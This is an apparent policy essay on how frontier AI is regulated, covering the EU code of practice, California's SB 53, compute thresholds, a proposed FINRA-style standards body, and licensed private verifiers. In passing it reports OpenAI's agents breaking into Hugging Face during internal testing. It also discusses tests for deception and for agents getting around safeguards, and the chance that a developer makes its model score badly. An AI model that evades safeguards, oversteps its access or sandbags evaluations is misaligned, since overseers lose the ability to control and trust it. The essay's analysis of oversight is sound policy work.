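Companies that had signed the code by the start of August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories contained no major Chinese developer. Refusing to sign the code matters less than refusing to sign the White House accord, because Meta has the same legal duties in Europe whether it signs or not.

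Much of the code is still fairly general. The European Commission has published a legal study on how to interpret one of its commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company has to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A company can complete such a checklist without knowing much about its models, but doing so makes it harder for people there to deny responsibility afterwards.

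The Act lets companies rely on the code until harmonised standards are available. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. A company that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers, whereas following the code doesn't give that presumption. The standards bodies missed their 2025 target for the first set, which concerns high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. The EU has since postponed the rules that depend on those standards to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies still rely on the code for general-purpose models.

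The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines (Gao 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), a power that neither American law gives to anyone. Three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests are the lowest step on the enforcement pyramid and a sensible place to start.

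Whether the AI Office can take much stronger enforcement action depends partly on its staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), who have to keep up with several companies that each release new models every few months. The office also depends on others to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers.

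### When the plan itself is weak

A company can write an undemanding plan and follow it fully. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten matters, and an honest description of a poor approach satisfies that requirement. No official can reject the plan. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to companies' frameworks would not in themselves be a breach.

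The law can give companies a reason to write vague safety plans. A company that promises to stop at a precise test result risks a fine if it continues, but it could hardly breach a promise to "consider appropriate measures". In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, but replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. A company has a considerable advantage in such disputes because it drafts the rule, tests the model and then explains what the rule meant.

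SB 53 deals with this mostly through publicity. Rivals, researchers and journalists can compare the plans, and a company that weakens its own has to give a reason. On a literal reading, however, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new version and wait up to 30 days after the change to explain it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The law requires a company to justify that kind of change but does not prevent it.

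Publicity has some value because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company risks breaking the law if it publishes an impressive plan that its staff ignore. Employees who know the plan is being ignored can tell the Attorney General. These provisions should work well when a company doesn't follow its plan, but badly when it follows a plan that sets a low standard.

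EU law deals with this better on paper, because companies have a duty to reduce systemic risk whatever their plans say. If the Commission evaluates a model and finds a serious risk, it can demand further safeguards even if the company fully followed its own framework. But the Commission would then have to show that the company's judgement was wrong, and it has far fewer specialists than the company. The code helps the Commission only a little, since it lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. For now this power is mainly a threat, though a company that could lose access to the European market has good reason to take it seriously.

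California may move in the same direction. In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who has read the bill clause by clause, strongly supports it apart from some technical problems and thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

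### Where a compute threshold draws the line

All three laws use the amount of computation used in training to determine which models they cover. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. Both American laws use a figure of 10^26 operations, and Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

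SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because a company needs only one model above the law's compute threshold to be covered. The law defines a *frontier model* as one that used more than 10^26 operations in training, and a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained such a model or started to, whether or not they released it. Kaplan's statement concerned only "most" of the year's released models, so some may be above the threshold. One commenter on backslashN's post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are among them. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

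But most of the duties then apply only to the company's frontier models. Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its own staff, and another with 5 × 10^25 that it sells to the public and that performs almost as well. The safety plan has to cover the internal model, and the state receives summaries of the risks from its use. The public model needs no transparency report. If it causes a catastrophe, SB 53 encourages the company to report this but does not require it. The company may choose to cover the smaller model in its plan, and a court might then have to decide whether breaking that part of the plan counts as a violation.

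The law's protection for employees applies to foundation models in general, so a safety employee at a covered company can report a catastrophic danger even from a model below the threshold. A company with no model above the threshold has none of these duties, however capable its models are.

The answer also depends on how a company counts computation. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that Kaplan's figure includes these later stages, so leaving them out does not explain the low numbers. SB 53 is less clear about smaller models that learn from examples produced by a larger one, since it does not mention the computation used for the larger model. The EU's AI Act handles this better, because its preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training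 data.

Europe's threshold is also ten times lower than California's, so a Claude model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would be above it. Some Claude models may still be below it, since Anthropic says that many of its models used considerably less than 10^26. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The threshold therefore creates only a presumption, which is a better use of a rough measure than California's cut-off.

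Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the models that matter, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argues that it would burden smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. He put that threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations he associated with leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some frontier models had used less than a tenth of that 10^27, so the gap is often much narrower than Sacks suggested. His concern about small companies is reasonable, but a separate test of company size can address it.

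SB 27, another California bill of 7 December, covers developers that have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its main purpose is to slow AI development, which is far more ambitious than anything in SB 53. Its definition of a developer would suit a milder law just as well, provided the duties covered all of a company's highly capable models instead of only those above a compute threshold.

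SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. These criteria favour thresholds based on computing power or spending over tests of what a model can do. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature acts, and gains in efficiency will allow increasingly capable models to fall below it.

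## An industry-funded standards body under government supervision

Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation want developers to fund a private body whose technical staff would write one set of tests for all of them, and a government agency could overrule it. They hope this would solve two problems: companies may write weak safety plans for themselves, and legislatures may take years to correct a threshold that no longer works. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

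### How FINRA works

FINRA's power comes from the Maloney Act of 1938. Congress had created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, but the new agency could not watch the thousands of dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges, so the Act let dealers form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one in 1939. On 30 July 2007, it combined its regulation of member firms with that of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA (SEC, 2009).

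Since 1983, federal law has required nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to such an association. A firm therefore can't escape a rule it dislikes by resigning, and a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close.

FINRA's members pay fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. It also collects fines, but FINRA (2026) says it accounts for them separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them. This gives FINRA's staff less reason to fine firms to raise money.

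FINRA's board has 22 seats, with ten for the industry, one for the chief executive and 11 for public members. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, three of them from small firms, and the board appoints the other governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward.

FINRA's staff examine firms regularly, and riskier ones more often. They can demand records and testimony, and can bar people who refuse. If they find a violation, they bring a case before a hearing panel. A firm that loses can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Penalties range from censure to fines, suspension, and expulsion, so FINRA has a nearly complete enforcement pyramid of its own.

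The SEC also controls FINRA's rulebook. In June 2026, FINRA's board approved a proposal on remote inspections but still had to file it with the SEC (FINRA, 2026). The SEC publishes such proposals for comment and can take up to 240 days to decide a contested one. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

### FINRA's record

One of the organisation's clearest successes was making corporate bond prices public. Until 2002, an investor buying a bond usually could not see what others had just paid for it, and dealers profited from that ignorance. The NASD then made dealers report their trades and began publishing the prices. Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman estimated in 2006 that insurers' trading costs fell by about half on the bonds covered. The NASD imposed the rule even though it cost many of its own members money, but only after the SEC's chairman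 had publicly pressed for it.

Its worst failure came when the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices moved in eighths at the time, so this habit kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which the dealers pocketed, at a quarter of a dollar or more. In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had inadequately investigated and enforced some of its rules and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. In the settlement, the NASD agreed to 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance.

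The professors found the pattern in price data that anyone could study. Outsiders have little comparable data about what happens inside an AI company, so industry capture of an AI standards body could probably go unnoticed for longer.

FINRA also missed Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. A special committee of its board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had warned FINRA between 2003 and 2005 about the certificates of deposit he was selling. Staff doubted that they had jurisdiction over certificates issued by an offshore bank. An AI body could make the same mistake if its authority began only when a company proposed to release a model, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal training and testing.

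FINRA now wants to undo part of the 1996 settlement. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the original conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that the board needs more industry expertise. The first point is fair, but firms still have an interest in how strictly their regulator treats them. An AI body could also start with an independent majority and lose it decades later, when few people remember why it was required.

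Critics disagree about who controls FINRA. Stoltmann and Edwards argue in *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry has substantial control over its operations. Burton argues in *Reforming FINRA* (2017) that it is largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public, and that it lacks the due process and transparency people expect of a regulator. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, doubts in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA is still self-regulation, because it has considerable state-backed control over its members. Even PIABA, a bar association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, thinks FINRA is "worth fixing". In *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems* (2026), the association praises FINRA's rulemaking but accuses it of neglecting investor protection for years.

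### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The month before, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Even companies that object to oversight in general may prefer a test they know about in advance to a sudden order.

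Industry would provide most of the money because the body would have to compete for scarce specialists and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Unlike the threshold of 10^26 operations in California and New York, this would catch a model that reached high capability with little computation. But a developer might have a reason to make its model score badly. Developers of frontier-class models would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff, secure their systems and fund safety research.

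At first, developers would voluntarily share each new model for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for deception, and for attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

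Hassabis does not say who would decide that the process was ready, or what score would count as a pass. Both decisions matter more than the length of the review. If companies could postpone the compulsory stage by disputing the tests, the body might remain voluntary for years. "Up to" also sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply.

The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. The companies would help develop the first tests, but eventually the body should have its own held-out tests, which developers do not see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer in other situations. Held-out tests make this harder, as long as the developer cannot read them in the logs when the body runs them.

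Under the proposal, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. This goes well beyond anything FINRA does for brokers. A slowdown would limit development, whereas the rest of the plan mostly governs the release of finished models.

The rules would also cover open-weight and foreign models, but not models below the frontier. A national body can keep a foreign company's hosted service out of the American market, but it has much less power over weights already published abroad, because Americans can download them.

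Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a public agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. At the compulsory stage, the two plans could affect developers in much the same way, because both would require them to get permission before releasing a model. They differ over who employs and pays the examiners.

### From the Treasury plan to a body without a supervisor

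On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the story, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to appeal to Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and to AI companies frustrated by inconsistent government decisions, and it would give both groups a larger role in setting safety standards.

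The SEC has decades of experience in supervising a private regulator but hardly any in testing AI models. The reported plan left unclear the SEC's role, the body's funding and the kinds of tests the body would require. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's version. David Sacks disagreed, saying that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval, as the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong new model.

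The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

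OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

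SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its founders had not agreed on whether it should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, already does some of this work, but some members of the working group think it has too few resources. Candidates for senior posts reportedly included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific advisers, Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

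| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Federal oversight, in a form he leaves open | An agreement among companies |
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Frontier developers, voluntarily and later by law | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | No release in the United States | Not announced |
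| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Oversight, and help with sensitive tests | None |

SAFA is inspired by FINRA but lacks compulsory membership and a supervising agency, the two features most responsible for FINRA's effectiveness. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the founders have not set out its enforcement powers. As planned, SAFA is a joint voluntary commitment with its own staff. It could still be useful, since a common format for incident reports would help everyone, and Congress could give legal powers to an existing body faster than it could create a new one.

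However, the signatories of the White House accord are due to appoint their auditors by the end of December, probably before SAFA can certify any.

### Who pays, who sees and who decides

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former government AI officials Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi and their co-author Kat Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work. They raise five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

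On independence, they compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company could switch to a more generous rating agency, whereas a brokerage firm has to pay FINRA regardless of how FINRA judges it. Compulsory fees set by a formula would give an AI body the same protection. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can displease any one of them with little risk to its budget. An AI body with five members might get a fifth of its budget from each, and all five might want the same lenient rule.

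They propose separating the task of defining "safe" and "tested" from building test equipment and running evaluations. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while companies could fund shared testing tools. This seems sensible, and affordable because writing standards costs far less than running large models. It would not remove every conflict of interest, since the experts who write the standards may still hope to work for the companies.

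National security is a harder problem, because FINRA's examinations have never produced information with national security value. A body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and its reports on dangerous abilities could help attackers. Hassabis proposes bringing in the national laboratories for sensitive tests. Some findings would then presumably be classified, so the body might have to certify a model based on results that most of its board could not read.

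Allied governments would also probably not accept a body paid for by American companies as the judge of international standards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government, according to the summary of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Both could be right, because the European Union might prefer an independent American body to a federal agency and still trust neither to decide what Europeans can use.

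The public may also want a say, because a body of security specialists might measure biological and cyber risks well while ignoring jobs and privacy. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for rules from Congress that give civil society, creators and users a voice. But making one technical body responsible for employment and inequality as well would slow it down, and its examiners have no special competence in either.

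Access is in theory the easiest of the five problems to solve, because a law could require companies to grant it. They now grant it at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Talent is harder to find, because most people who can test a frontier model well work for the companies that build them. The last problem, measurement, affects every kind of overseer. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, and a one-off certificate soon goes out of date.

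In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, uses lessons from finance to argue more generally that self-regulatory organisations can only ever be part of the answer. He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this concern. SAFA's founders do less to address it. They don't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but standards written by others could bind those developers later.

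The 2008 crisis is also a warning about voluntary first stages. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of the five largest American investment banks under a programme that the banks could join or leave freely. By September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that month and said it was now clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The episode shows that a supervisor can have trouble pressing a company that is free to leave. But poor supervision and bad bets on housing also contributed, so a compulsory programme might also have failed.

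Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. In 2024, he and Blair Levin called for an enforceable agreement on uniform safety standards in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*. Without one, they argued, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave everyone else with the consequences. SAFA in its reported form could not meet that demand, but a supervised body with compulsory membership could.

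An article in City Journal defends self-regulation as the most likely source of sensible measures, citing a poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI. The deadlock in Washington since July makes this argument somewhat stronger, because a private body may be all that anyone can set up this year. It could at least develop the tests a later law would need.

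### How much public power a private body may hold

Frazier sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority, partly because the science of testing requires large investments that government institutions are poorly suited to make. But he considers the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers.

The most basic barrier is the lack of legal authority to make companies take part. FINRA's authority comes from a statute. A president could set up a voluntary AI body by executive order, or tell federal agencies to buy only models that had passed its tests, and could use existing powers such as export controls to put some further pressure on developers. But requiring every developer to pass a private body's test before releasing a model in the United States would almost certainly take an act of Congress,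 so the stalled order could have delivered only the first half of Hassabis's plan.

Under the private non-delegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help a government agency only if that body remains subordinate to the agency. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission made the final decision.

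Horse racing shows how much control a US government agency may legally need over a private standards body. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. A federal appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could check whether the rules were consistent with the statute but could not change them at its own discretion. Congress then gave the commission power to modify the rules, and the same court accepted the rulemaking arrangement in 2024. It still objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts did not. In 2025, the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their decisions.

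*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* also concerns enforcement, and is the closest parallel to an AI company whose model fails a test. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage firm, to stop certain practices. It then accused Alpine of breaking the order thousands of times and began a fast procedure to expel it, under which expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win its claim that expulsion before SEC review was unconstitutional. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, but it let the disciplinary hearing go ahead, which one judge would have stopped as well.

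The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The court based it on the risk that expulsion would destroy the firm before any public official had reviewed the case. Holding back one model for a month would usually do much less damage to a large AI company, so a court might allow it. An indefinite ban on a small developer's only product would look much more like expulsion. In the safest design, the private body would test the model and recommend a stop, and a public official who can act within days would decide whether to order it.

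The same principle could slow down updates to the tests. If an agency had to approve every new benchmark in advance as a formal rule, a contested one might take most of a year, but Hassabis wants revisions every quarter. Securities law already has a faster track for some changes. New FINRA fees, for instance, take effect as soon as the SEC receives the filing (SEC, 2026), and the agency can suspend them afterwards. Congress could treat routine updates to AI tests the same way and require prior approval only for changes to what counts as a pass.

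### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of them, such as price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering their benefits. They weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Courts would normally weigh a shared safety test this way, and it has a good chance of surviving if the criteria are objective and the test is open to all developers. A promise by the leading companies to delay their next models is much riskier legally, because it limits competition directly.

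A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies could argue that they were limiting a hazard rather than protecting their prices, and a court might consider that argument. But the risk would be considerable, because private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

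Companies can use even ordinary standard-setting to block competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit once recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the company behind the scheme could be liable, even though the vote had followed the association's rules. A rule about open weights would raise similar suspicions if only companies that sell closed models had written it.

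Government supervision would leave the companies much better protected from antitrust suits. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit over how investment banks had sold new shares, because the SEC already regulated that conduct and a court's judgement might conflict with the agency's. This protection depends on the supervisor having authority over the conduct. The SEC has no authority over the pace of AI development, so placing a new body under it would not be enough unless Congress also gave the SEC that authority.

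Congress could write an explicit antitrust exemption, or let an agency order the slowdown on the private body's advice. With an agency order, the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another, which would also meet the constitutional objection to private power. The Defense Production Act already provides a more limited route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence.

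SAFA currently has no such protection. Its founders could describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable reply would reassure them, but it would not bind competitors, customers or state attorneys general, some of whom are already suing OpenAI over other matters.

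## Licensed private verifiers and insurers

An industry body such as SAFA would have no competitor to replace it if it did its job badly. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that several private bodies compete to check developers, while a government decides what these bodies must achieve and which of them may stay in business. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. In their "regulatory market", government makes that decision and developers pay private specialists to provide the technical skill.

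### How a regulatory market works

The scheme has four steps, which are easiest to follow for self-driving cars:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and leaves the method open.
2. It licenses several private regulators after judging whether each one's system can achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the field must sign a contract with one of them. The contract lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines, but the company can choose its regulator and switch to another.
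4. The government keeps auditing the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails.

A private regulator might collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that leads to crashes. The government would compare the accident rates of different regulators' clients. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that regulators compete on cost and convenience, not on how well they achieve public goals, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the target should therefore win clients.

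For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark work through the example of biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make a model do things it should refuse. A group of experts grants the licences. At first it judges applicants against the general principle that their testing should justify high confidence that a model does not help terrorists and other non-state groups make dangerous toxins. The group reviews the licensed companies often and replaces the principle with more specific measures as the science improves.

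### Verifiers in state law

The policy writer Dean Ball built on this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies would hold developers to a higher standard of care, and developers that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned the proposal into model legislation and calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

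Legal protection is the main reason for a developer to volunteer for certification. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, but a full liability shield would end the case once the developer produced its certificate. Weil (2026), a law professor, writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that California's SB 813 originally offered such a shield to developers that met the standards of an accredited private body. Weil objects that a shielded company only has reason to do what the certificate requires, whereas a company that can be sued has reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost.

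The legislature dropped the liability shield before Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, but the person suing can still argue that the auditor missed something.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations and the procedures for suspending them. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

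The law omits much of what Hadfield and Clark proposed. Developers don't have to choose a verifier, and the agency doesn't have to say how safe a model must be. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. In an earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member commission would have published safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The final law instead has working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

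The agency must consider six grounds for removing a verifier's designation, including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Harm caused by the verifier's clients is not one of them, although it could lead the agency to question the verifier's competence.

Other states have tried parts of the idea. Connecticut's pilot, which Fathom also describes as voluntary, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has only ordered a study (Fathom (2026)). Illinois's frontier AI bill, as the legislature passed it, instead requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which mostly means following its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers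 to hire licensed verifiers.

### Shopping for an easy verifier

The most obvious objection is that developers will hire whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Weil also draws the comparison with credit-rating agencies. It fits verifiers better than an industry body with compulsory fees, because developers can switch verifiers. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but a strict verifier can still lose the client the following year. Competition could then lower standards, although the scheme relies on competition to raise them.

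Hadfield and Clark reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. This could work for cars, because crashes are common enough for the government to see which verifiers' clients have too many. Disasters caused by frontier models should be rare, so a verifier's record is weak evidence of its quality. Suppose that each client of a careless verifier has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, ten times the chance for a careful verifier's clients. If the careless verifier has three clients, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will cause a disaster in ten years. The government would have to judge how well the verifier tests models, which is much harder than counting accidents.

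The small number of developers makes this worse. Half a dozen companies may support only two or three verifiers with the necessary skill, and closing one could leave its clients without a replacement. In 2005, American prosecutors let the accounting firm KPMG avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters, when only four large audit firms were left. Hadfield and Clark recognise the problem and suggest limiting the share of the market that one regulator can serve, but this would not increase the number of experts.

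Industry groups opposing AB 1405 told California's legislature that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this partly as a reason to act, since auditors need agreed rules about who may audit and against what standard. Hadfield and Clark also expect a guaranteed market to attract new companies. Both points are plausible over several years, but if a law made certification compulsory before enough good verifiers existed, developers would have to wait or accept poor ones.

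### An insurer that the developers own

Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer, which loses money if it is too lenient. His example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. Buyers' concern for their own safety is a weaker check on frontier AI, because much of the harm can fall on other people.

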